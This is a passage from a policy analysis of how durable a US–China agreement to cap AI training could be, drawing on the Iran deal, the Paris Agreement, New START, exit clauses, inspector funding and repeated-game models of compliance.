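*q* = 0.9 × 0.7ⁿ.

This gives 0.63 after one new term, 0.44 after two and 0.3087 after three, which is just below the requirement. With four-year terms, the guarantee would stop deterring a cheater between eight and twelve years after the agreement began, depending on when in the first term the governments signed it.

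The result is very sensitive to the invented figure of 0.7.

| Chance that a new term keeps the guarantor willing | *q* after one new term | *q* after three | New terms through which the guarantee still deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 10 |

The formula assumes that a guarantor that becomes unwilling stays unwilling, but a later government might renew the promise. If an unwilling guarantor has a 30% chance of becoming willing again at each new term, *q* falls to 0.66, 0.56 and 0.53 over successive terms, then settles at 0.5. The average never drops below the requirement.

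A violator can, however, wait to cheat until there is a government in office that it expects to do nothing. With the original numbers, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the first four governments, including the one that signed, would be unwilling to act. If breakout takes less than one term, a single unwilling government may give the violator enough time.

The calculation also leaves out events that would strengthen a guarantor's will, such as an AI disaster, and treats re-election of the same leader like a change of leader. It holds the gain from cheating and the chance of exposure constant, although both would change with the technology. Several guarantors with elections in different years would be less likely to lose their will at the same time, unless the same political movement won all of those elections.

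### The Iran deal, from inspections to war

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It agreed to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% (a bomb needs about 90%) and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties would lift their sanctions related to Iran's nuclear program.

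In March 2015, before the Iran nuclear deal was concluded, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Barack Obama did not submit the deal as a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In September only 42 of the 100 senators sided with him, enough to block a vote on a resolution rejecting the deal.

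The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the required first steps, and the sanctions were lifted. Its inspectors then reported every few months that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, a substance used in some reactors, and corrected this by shipping some abroad.

Trump had campaigned against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. He certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017, refused a third time in October and withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that important limits would expire after 10 or 15 years, and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Israel had also just published stolen Iranian files on past nuclear weapons work that Iran had always denied. These were serious arguments that the terms were not good enough, but they did not show that Iran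 was breaking them. The day after Trump's announcement, the head of the IAEA said that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments.

The European parties stayed in the deal but could not deliver its benefits. The United States threatened to penalise foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European companies left. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in steps in mid-2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and had restricted inspectors' access. In early 2023, a senior American defence official said that Iran could produce material for a bomb in about 12 days.

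Biden tried to restore the deal after he took office in 2021. Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden had no power to give. A hardliner, Ebrahim Raisi, won Iran's presidency in June 2021, and the talks stopped for five months while his government prepared its position. They collapsed in 2022.

Trump opened new talks in 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. The agency estimated that Iran had held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. UN sanctions returned in September under the procedure that bypassed the veto, and American and Israeli strikes resumed in February 2026. Ng reported that in November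 Trump still listed "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon" among the interests he shared with Xi.

Accurate inspection therefore did not save the deal, which ended because one of its most powerful members openly chose to break it. Iran had partly protected itself by keeping much of its equipment in storage, which let it resume enrichment quickly. Idle data centres would help the parties to an AI pause in a similar way.

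The case also shows the limits of the alliance studies. An alliance usually has domestic supporters, such as the armed forces that train with the ally. The Iran deal was an agreement with an enemy, and few American voters or companies had much to lose if it ended. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be closer to the Iran deal in this respect.

### Leaving the Paris Agreement twice

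The Paris Agreement on climate change had no outside enforcer either. Obama brought the United States into it in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, and the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026.

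The Paris Agreement survived the US withdrawal because almost every other country stayed, and because a few years of higher American emissions did not give the United States an irreversible lead. The US could also rejoin within weeks. Under an AI agreement that caps training, a country that left for four years might gain an irreversible lead.

### What Trump can promise Xi

American AI policy has also changed with the presidency. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. At the Paris AI summit three weeks later, the United States refused to sign the closing statement, although it had signed one on AI safety in Britain in 2023. In May 2025, the Commerce Department rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, two days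 before it was due to take effect (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*).

Policy can also reverse without an election, so a partner that expected Trump to stay in office would still have had trouble predicting his policy. His administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July. In December it decided to allow the stronger H200, but it tightened its chip controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026. Dodge and Hochberg also report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department demanded that the American company Anthropic treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that Anthropic withdrew them from public release.

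Trump's party then lost heavily in the November midterm elections, and Democrats won control of Congress. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, that Trump's approach to China had not changed as a result. That is plausible, since Trump still runs foreign policy. But an AI agreement may need money for inspectors, new laws for American companies or a Senate vote, and Trump now needs Democratic support for all three.

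The midterms may also favour deals with quick and visible results. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that a farm trade deal could help Trump politically after his party's losses in agricultural states, and would be easier than a deal on AI or chips. Few voters would notice the benefits of an AI limit before 2028, since the main benefit would be the absence of a disaster.

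Trump told Xi that relations would be trouble-free "as long as you and I are in charge", probably as a compliment. The US constitution bars Trump from a third term, so he had about 26 months left in office on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

Promises with a known end date can weaken well before it. A government that expected an AI deal to lapse in January 2029 would have reason to prepare, for instance by building data centres that it could immediately switch to training. Its rival would see the construction and might start building too. The deal could then fail in 2028 even if both leaders had meant to keep it until they left office.

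### Whether China's promises are firmer

Xi has led China since 2012. In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the limit of two presidential terms, so no law requires him to leave by a set date. He can expect to be in office for more of an agreement's later benefits than an American president can, and foreign governments cannot wait for an election to replace him. Both facts strengthen a Chinese promise while he remains in power.

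Xi is 73 and has named no successor. The study by Leeds and colleagues suggests that a leader with new supporters endangers agreements more in an authoritarian state than in a democracy. A promise's reliability depends on both the number of leadership changes and the risk each one poses. Over 20 years the United States would have five presidential elections. If a promise has a 70% chance of surviving each one, it has a 17% chance of surviving all five. If China changes leader only once in that time, and its promise has a 40% chance of surviving the change, China's promise is more reliable. If American institutions raise the chance at each election to 90%, the American promise has a 59% chance of surviving all five and is more reliable than China's.

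A long-serving leader can also break his own promise. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies recorded fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China denied. Xi was in power throughout, so if the accusation was true, having the same leader did not ensure that China kept the agreement.

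Dodge and Hochberg think China's government favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that treaties generally have legal force in the United States and allied countries, so companies there will more or less obey them, while the Chinese Communist Party can make sure the same rules are not obeyed in China. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear arms control. They think China also wants to slow down a competitor that is still ahead of it.

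The argument has some force. An American company planning a banned training run would have to worry about courts, journalists, Congress and its own employees. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme would have been much harder to hide in an open society. But the article is advocacy and offers little direct evidence of how China has behaved in arms control. Most of its evidence comes from trade policy and from other countries. American institutions are also less of a check on secret military projects, which few people know about and courts rarely review.

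A state that obeys a treaty while it is in force can still leave it. Trump left the Iran deal openly, and American law did not stop him. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about cheating, the United States has more reason to fear a secret Chinese training run, while China has more reason to fear an open American withdrawal. Inspectors could reduce the risk of a secret training run but not of a withdrawal, so China would need some way to make the next president lose something by leaving.

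Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should reject AI arms control and use its control over chips to hold China back. The difference in legal systems does not by itself justify that policy, since it could equally be a reason to insist on inspections. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that verification of AI is almost impossible. This claim is too strong for very large data centres, but it is more plausible for small hidden sites and for what a model can do.

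### What ratification and domestic law can add

Governments often try to bind their successors. Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, compared defence pacts, which commit later leaders to close military cooperation, with consultation pacts, which leave them more choice. She expected governments to choose defence pacts when their likely successors disagreed with them about the alliance, when they thought they would soon lose power, and when the cost was not too high. Data on alliances from 1945 to 2003 supported this. A president who wanted an AI limit and expected the other party to win might therefore press hardest for a binding treaty just before leaving office.

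The strongest international commitment the United States can make is a treaty approved by two thirds of the senators voting. Buisseret and Bernhardt note that presidents can avoid that vote by using executive agreements or non-binding commitments, and give the Iran deal as an example. The table shows what happened to six well-known agreements.

| Agreement | Senate approval | What later presidents did |
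|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Bush withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Trump withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate, 1997 | No | Bush abandoned it in 2001 |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Trump stayed in, Biden extended it, and it expired in 2026 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | No | Trump left in 2018 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No | Trump left, Biden rejoined, Trump left again |

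The first president from the other party abandoned each of the three agreements that lacked Senate approval, while the three approved treaties remained in force for 15 to 31 years. Agreements that can win two thirds of the Senate already have support in both parties, so this difference may reflect that support more than the effect of ratification itself. Kyoto lacked such support. Before its negotiators had finished, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty on such terms.

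Ratification also does not stop a US president from withdrawing from a treaty. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he could end the treaty alone. Presidents have treated withdrawal as their own decision ever since. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States out of the UN's 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

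A drawback of requiring a treaty is that 34 US senators can block it. Other governments should therefore wait for the Senate vote before making irreversible concessions, which France failed to do in 1919.

Investment treaties provide a larger set of cases. These treaties protect foreign companies from government actions such as seizing their property. McWard and Park (2024), in *Divided We Fall, United We Prosper*, argue that right-wing governments in developing democracies use them to constrain later left-wing ones. Brazil's president Fernando Henrique Cardoso signed several, but the legislature ratified none, and Brazil stopped signing them after the left-wing Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won power. Bolivia had ratified its treaty with the United States, and when it ended the treaty in 2012, the terms continued to protect existing investments for another ten years.

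They also found that investment treaties ended sooner when the governments that made them faced fewer obstacles to getting a deal approved at home. This may be relevant to the United States after the midterms. A president who needs votes from both parties will find it harder to conclude an AI treaty, but a treaty that passes might last longer. Investment treaties are a distant comparison, however, because foreign companies can sue a government that breaks one.

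Congress could pass a law that makes it harder for a president to leave an AI agreement. In 2023 it barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could also write the agreement's cap into American law, with penalties for companies that exceeded it. A new president would then need both houses to repeal the law, and could not cancel it by order the way Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI.

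A law still depends on the president to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell its American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he arranged a sale. An AI law would depend less on the president if, for example, it let competitors sue a company that broke the cap, or required companies to give inspectors access without a presidential order.

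A law with automatic penalties, like the sales bans that middle powers could pass in advance, would make a guarantor more likely to stay willing through each new term. Raising that probability from 0.7 to 0.9 would extend the guarantee from two terms to ten, although nobody has measured how much any particular law would raise it.

China could also ratify an agreement and pass laws to carry it out. Officials and companies would then know what the leadership wanted, and officials might find it inconvenient to ignore the laws. But the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, so no Chinese company or citizen could use the laws to hold Xi or his successor to the agreement.

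## Limited mandates, budgets, expiry dates and exit clauses

The body that checks compliance with an AI agreement may close, run short of money or lose a member even if every government that signed the agreement still wants to keep it. How easily this can happen depends on whether the body's mandate needs renewal, whether its members can cut its budget, whether the agreement expires on a set date, and whether a party has the right to leave.

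| Limit | What happens if nobody acts | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate that needs renewal | The body closes | Any state that can block the renewal |
| Budget that members can cut | The budget continues, but only if members pay | The largest payers |
| Agreement with an expiry date | The agreement ends | The party that would do better without it |
| Right to leave | The agreement continues | The party that would lose least by leaving |

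The middle column matters because a state that wants to weaken an institution can usually block a decision more easily than win one.

### Who can refuse a renewal

The UN Security Council usually authorises a peace mission for six or twelve months at a time. Short terms let it adjust a mission's task as events change and close missions that are no longer useful. They also let any permanent member close a mission by vetoing its renewal. In 1999, China vetoed the renewal of a small UN force stationed in Macedonia to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading there. China said the country had become stable, but Macedonia had recognised Taiwan a month earlier. Fighting broke out in Macedonia two years later, though nobody can know whether the force would have prevented it.

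Verification bodies face the same risk. Russia vetoed an extension for the joint team investigating chemical attacks in Syria. In March 2024 it also vetoed another year for the experts who monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. Russia was reportedly buying ammunition from North Korea at the time. The sanctions had no end date and stayed in force, but the UN lost the people who reported violations. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries later set up their own monitoring team. It can do much of the same work, but it will find it harder to convince other countries because all its members come from critics of North Korea.

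The UN Security Council created its Kosovo mission in 1999 for an initial 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Russia can veto any decision to close it. The mission still exists, although the United States has argued for years that it should wind down. An AI verification body with the same kind of mandate would also be hard to close, whereas one that needed the Council's approval every year would give Washington and Beijing a chance to shut it down before an unwelcome report.

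### Who pays the inspectors

In October 2025 the UN announced that it would send home about a quarter of the troops and police in 11 peace missions, or 13,000 to 14,000 people, because it lacked money. According to Reuters' *UN to Slash a Quarter of Peacekeepers Globally Over Funding* (2025), the United States owed more than $2.8 billion and had promised to pay $680 million of it shortly. Trump had also cancelled about $800 million that Congress had set aside for peacekeeping. The two states that an AI body would most need to inspect are responsible for about half of the peacekeeping budget, the United States for more than 26% and China for nearly 24%.

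They also owe 45% of the IAEA's budget and increasingly pay late, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned in June that it could not meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. Members risk losing their votes only when they are more than two years behind, so a state can withhold money for a long time without penalty.

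OPCW members must pay their contributions in full within 30 days of the request, according to a draft decision that set the 2026 total at about €80 million (OPCW, 2025). The Times of Israel reported that by October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share. The unpaid €13.6 million made up about two thirds of the €20 million shortfall reported in TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The organisation had already used up an €8 million reserve, enough for about five weeks of normal spending. It planned to pause some work in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors are preparing to destroy the weapons that Assad hid.

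The United States has long paid many of its international dues late in the calendar year because its budget year starts in October, not necessarily to apply pressure. But inspectors lose the same visits whatever the motive. In the earlier example, a system with a 20% chance of detecting a secret project each month caught 49% of projects within three months. If losing 25% of the budget reduced the monthly chance to 15%, the system would catch only 39%. A large contributor that planned to cheat could cause this drop by paying late.

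Members could reduce this leverage by paying several years in advance, or by funding inspections with a small fee on each advanced chip their companies sell. A state could still refuse to pay the next instalment, but the inspectors would have time to find other money.

### Why cooperation can fail before the end date

Suppose states A and B agree to cap training for exactly four years, and each decides once a year whether to comply. As before, each gets 3 points if both keep the cap and 1 if both race. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets −10.

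Nobody can later punish a state for cheating in the fourth year. Each state therefore does better by cheating that year whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the cap, and 1 instead of −10 if the other cheats. Both can foresee this in the third year. Since they will race in the fourth year anyway, neither can gain anything by keeping the cap in the third, so they cheat then as well. The same reasoning applies to the second year and then to the first. Game theorists call this a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 4 points over the four years, instead of the 12 it would have had if both had kept the cap.

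The result changes if nobody knows when the agreement will end. Let *d* be the chance each year that it continues for another year, and suppose that any cheating ends cooperation for good. If both states always keep the cap, each expects 3 / (1 − *d*) points in total. A state that cheats now expects 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping the cap is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

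Two states can rationally comply with an agreement that has a 50% chance of ending each year, even though it lasts only two years on average. By the same logic, an agreement certain to end after forty years would fail in its first year.

The argument depends on assumptions too strict to describe how governments behave in practice. Both states must know exactly when the agreement ends, and neither can care how its conduct affects anything afterwards, such as a later treaty or trade. Each must also be certain that the other will cheat in the final year.

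Relaxing the last assumption makes a large difference. Suppose two years remain and B will keep the cap this year. A thinks there is a chance *r* that B will also keep it next year if A has not cheated. If A cheats now, it gets 5 points and then 1. If it waits until the final year to cheat, it gets 3 and then, on average, 5*r* + (1 − *r*). Waiting is better if *r* is above 50%. The economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that in a long game, even a small chance of this kind can keep both players cooperating until near the end.

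Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that students who repeatedly played ten-round games in a laboratory learned to cooperate for most of each game and stopped shortly before the end. They stopped earlier as they gained experience. An expiry date therefore seems to threaten cooperation mainly near the end of an agreement. For an AI cap, that may be the most dangerous time for cooperation to fail, because a state that gained an irreversible lead in the final year would no longer need the other state's cooperation.

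### New START kept its limits but lost its inspections

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, had a known end date for its last five years. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one five-year extension, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026). Trump's first administration did not want to extend it with Russia alone and tried to bring China into three-way talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. China did not join, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed.

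By then, on-site inspections had stopped. The two governments agreed to suspend them in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, which also ended the exchange of data. RFE/RL reported that Thomas Wright, a former National Security Council official, called what remained a "zombie extension".

Both sides signalled that they were keeping to the limits, and Chatham House noted in January 2026 that there was no evidence of large-scale breaches. If the unravelling argument applied fully, both should have exceeded the limits as 2026 approached. Extra warheads would have gained either side little, because each could already destroy the other. Satellites also make it hard to build new missile silos or submarines secretly. Neither reason applies well to AI, where a hidden training run might be both valuable and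 hard to detect.

Satellite monitoring has limits even for missiles, because satellites cannot count the warheads inside one. Austin Long, a former Defense Department official quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, said the inspections had helped American intelligence agencies understand Russian forces and helped the Russians understand American ones.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited US and Russian strategic weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reported that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally, but that Washington asked for a new, "modernized" treaty. Because the parties had already used the treaty's only extension, they would have needed a new agreement to keep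 a binding cap, even if both were willing.

An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by staying in force until a replacement takes effect, and by making any pause in inspections end automatically after, say, 90 days. With such a limit, Russia could still have refused to let inspectors in, but it would have had to do so openly in 2020 instead of letting a pause for health reasons continue.

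### The treaty that became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a limited term, but its parties later extended it indefinitely. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted an unlimited treaty from the start. Italy and several other countries without nuclear weapons were reluctant to renounce them forever while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate about disarmament. As a compromise, the parties agreed to hold a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970 to decide how long to extend it.

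At that conference, in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons accepted an indefinite extension in exchange for a stronger system of reviews every five years, a commitment to complete a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has still not taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. The states that had granted the extension could complain at each review, but they could no longer bargain by threatening to withhold renewal.

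The extension made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, but a party may still leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must describe those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it alone judges whether they are serious enough. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the three months were up. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The other parties have never formally agreed whether the withdrawal was valid.

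Three months' notice of withdrawal could be too short for an AI pause. In an earlier example, A needed six months to restart its training programme. If B prepares quietly and begins training on the day its notice ends, it gains a three-month lead with three months' notice but no lead with six. The notice period should therefore be at least as long as the slowest party needs to restart, and inspectors should stay in place until it ends. A state that suspends its notice should have to restart the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

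A longer notice period would not take away what a departing state had already gained from membership. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chip exporters could put the same condition in their sales contracts, although they would struggle to recover chips from a government that refused to return them.

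### The exit terms that states choose

Huikuri and Shim (2024) examined the exit terms of more than 2,500 investment treaties in *Never Let Me Go*. Only 3% let a party leave at any time. Another 49% allowed exit after an initial term, and 35% allowed it only during a limited window, after which the treaty renewed automatically. A government that missed the 12-month window in the 2008 treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg union would be bound for another 20 years.

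Many of these treaties also have a survival clause, which continues to protect existing investments after a party has left. (Investment lawyers call it a sunset clause, a phrase that elsewhere means an expiry date.) Huikuri and Shim added up the initial term, the notice period and the survival period to find how long a state would stay bound if it gave notice the day after ratifying. The totals ranged from six months to 51 years.

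They also found that the strictness of the terms depended on who was investing. The richer partner, whose companies usually do most of the investing, tends to have more influence over the text. When that partner was a democracy, it agreed to longer commitments with less democratic countries. For the most democratic investing countries, the main estimates imply commitments about 2.7 years longer with a partner at the bottom of a ten-point democracy scale than with one at the top. They found no such pattern when the investing country was authoritarian. They argue that a democracy wants to stay free to change policy after an election, and gives up some of that freedom when it distrusts the other side.

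By this reasoning, the United States would want a long commitment from China in an AI agreement, but the same commitment would bind the next American president. However, the study is a draft, and investment treaties rarely affect national survival. A state that expected an irreversible lead in AI would also care little about whether leaving the agreement was unlawful.

Waiting periods can still be useful, as the Paris climate agreement shows. No party could give notice of withdrawal during its first three years as a member, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. These rules delayed the first American exit so long that the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days, as Huikuri and Shim note. The three-year wait had already passed when Trump gave notice again in January 2025, so only the one-year notice period applied, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d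 (Depositary Notification)* (2025).

### What the United States left in 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 organisations and agreements. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, but not the IAEA or the OPCW. The entry closest to arms control is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons.

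For the UN bodies on the list, withdrawal means that the United States stops participating in or funding them, as far as the law permits. Leaving a treaty takes longer. The United States gave formal notice that it was leaving the UN climate convention, which the order also covered, on 27 February 2026 and remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) found the order's practical effect hard to measure because the administration was already disengaging from some of the bodies. In September, the United States also left a European anti-corruption watchdog, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

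The omission of the IAEA and the OPCW suggests that the United States still saw some value in weapons inspectors. Yet the OPCW did not receive most of its US funding that same year. A government can stop paying without serving a notice period or explaining which of its supreme interests are at risk. Strict exit clauses would therefore do little to protect an AI verification body whose largest members could withhold their dues.

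### National testing institutes as inspectors

Governments that wanted inspectors quickly might turn to the institutes that already test AI models. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order but kept the institute, and in June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that in September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

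Neither institute can force a company to submit a model. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the American centre relies on voluntary agreements, and nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to act on its advice. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but Transformer judged it more influential within its own government. OpenAI and Anthropic each published documents about recent models that listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

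Money may explain part of the difference. Lee and Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put the American centre's annual budget at $15 million and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives $10 million for the American centre, about one eighth of the British budget. The American figure is uncertain, but both accounts put the British budget at $80 million to $90 million, roughly what the OPCW has for its work worldwide.

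The American centre has had little protection from interference by the government that funds it. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the Commerce Department named an acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

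Critics told the Associated Press that the government might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right about an office that advises a president. But China would have little reason to believe an American inspector under White House control, especially since the centre's official tasks include protecting American technology from "burdensome" foreign rules.

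China has no single equivalent. Lee and Hedlin report that several ministries and agencies share oversight, while many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models. The national institutes might be more useful supplying staff and test methods to an international body. They could also prepare their countries' declarations for that body to check, as national nuclear authorities do for the IAEA.

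### How often the rules should change

The best argument for short mandates is that rules about AI become outdated quickly. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. If that pace continued through a four-year term, agents that could complete one-hour tasks at the start would be completing tasks of about two working years by the end. The trend may slow, but even if task length doubled only every eight months, they would be completing 64-hour tasks.

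A cap on computation would also become less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cited, then after four years a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have required 81 times as much computation when the cap was set. An expiring mandate forces governments to notice such changes and lets them close a body that has not kept up.

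But members can review a body's rules without putting its existence to a vote. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 group of rich democracies founded it in 1989, and governments renewed its mandate for fixed periods until 2019, when ministers made the mandate open-ended. FATF (2019) explained that the threats it dealt with were "enduring concerns" that needed sustained political commitment. Ministers also decided to meet every two years to set its direction (FATF, 2022), so they can still correct the organisation, but it does not close if they disagree.

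The FATF's technical rules kept changing. By June 2019 it was already revising how it assesses countries, to cover a new requirement on cryptocurrencies and similar assets, and it aimed to finish by October, according to the Eurasian Group's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 16-21 June 2019* (2019). It could move this fast partly because its standards are not a treaty that parliaments have to ratify. Its open-ended mandate did not settle its finances, however, and FATF (2024) recorded a promise by ministers to increase its core funding. The FATF's members also broadly agree that they want to catch criminals, whereas the parties to an AI cap would be restraining each other.

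Some treaties allow quick revision too. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered if it includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months later. The OPCW's members can add chemicals to their control lists without a new treaty, but they were slower to act on the Novichok nerve agents. They listed these in November 2019, 20 months after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. At one doubling every four months, AI agents would go through five doublings in those 20 months.

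An AI agreement could combine a permanent treaty and inspectorate with a cap that members review every six months. If every change needed the consent of both the United States and China, either country could block a revision when it gained from an outdated cap. If a majority could change the cap, either country might leave for fear that other members would use the vote against it. Members could instead agree that the cap falls automatically as training methods improve, unless both countries vote to stop it.

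Lowering the cap would keep the rule up to date but make it much harder to verify. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² to offset four years of the efficiency gains that Scher and colleagues cite. A hidden cluster of 100 H100 chips could reach the new cap in less than four days, compared with nine and a half months for the original.

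## Agreements designed to need less trust in a guarantor

Guarantors can lose their will to act, inspectors can run out of money and treaties can expire, so the parties to an AI agreement might prefer one that depends less on outsiders. In a self-enforcing agreement, each party complies out of its own interest, without an outside enforcer. Such an agreement usually still needs inspectors to detect cheating.

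### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose states A and B play the same yearly game with no end date. Each year, a state gets *T* (the temptation) if it alone cheats, *R* (the reward) if both keep the cap, and *P* (the punishment) if both race. In the earlier examples these were 5, 3 and 1. The result also depends on each government's discount factor, δ, which is how much a point next year is worth to it now. A government with a δ of 0.9 values 10 points next year as much as 9 points today.

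Under permanent retaliation, any cheating makes both states race forever. A state that always keeps the cap expects *R* / (1 − δ) points. A state that cheats gets *T* once and *P* every year after that, or *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ). Keeping the cap is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With the numbers above, δ has to be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. If the agreement might also end for other reasons, δ has to be multiplied by the agreement's chance of surviving each year. If a government's δ is 0.9 and that chance is 80%, the result is 0.72, which is still above 0.5.

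With a δ of 0.9 and no other risk to the agreement, the threat would deter cheating even if retaliation began five years late. Retaliation would not have to be permanent either. Two years of racing would take 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 points from the cheater after discounting, more than the 2 points it gained. The threat of a short punishment is also easier to believe, because racing hurts the state that retaliates too. If the alarm was false, a short punishment also does less damage.

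The formula shows when an agreement can last, but not that states will reach one. If each state expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping, so a race can also sustain itself.

### A lead that retaliation cannot reverse

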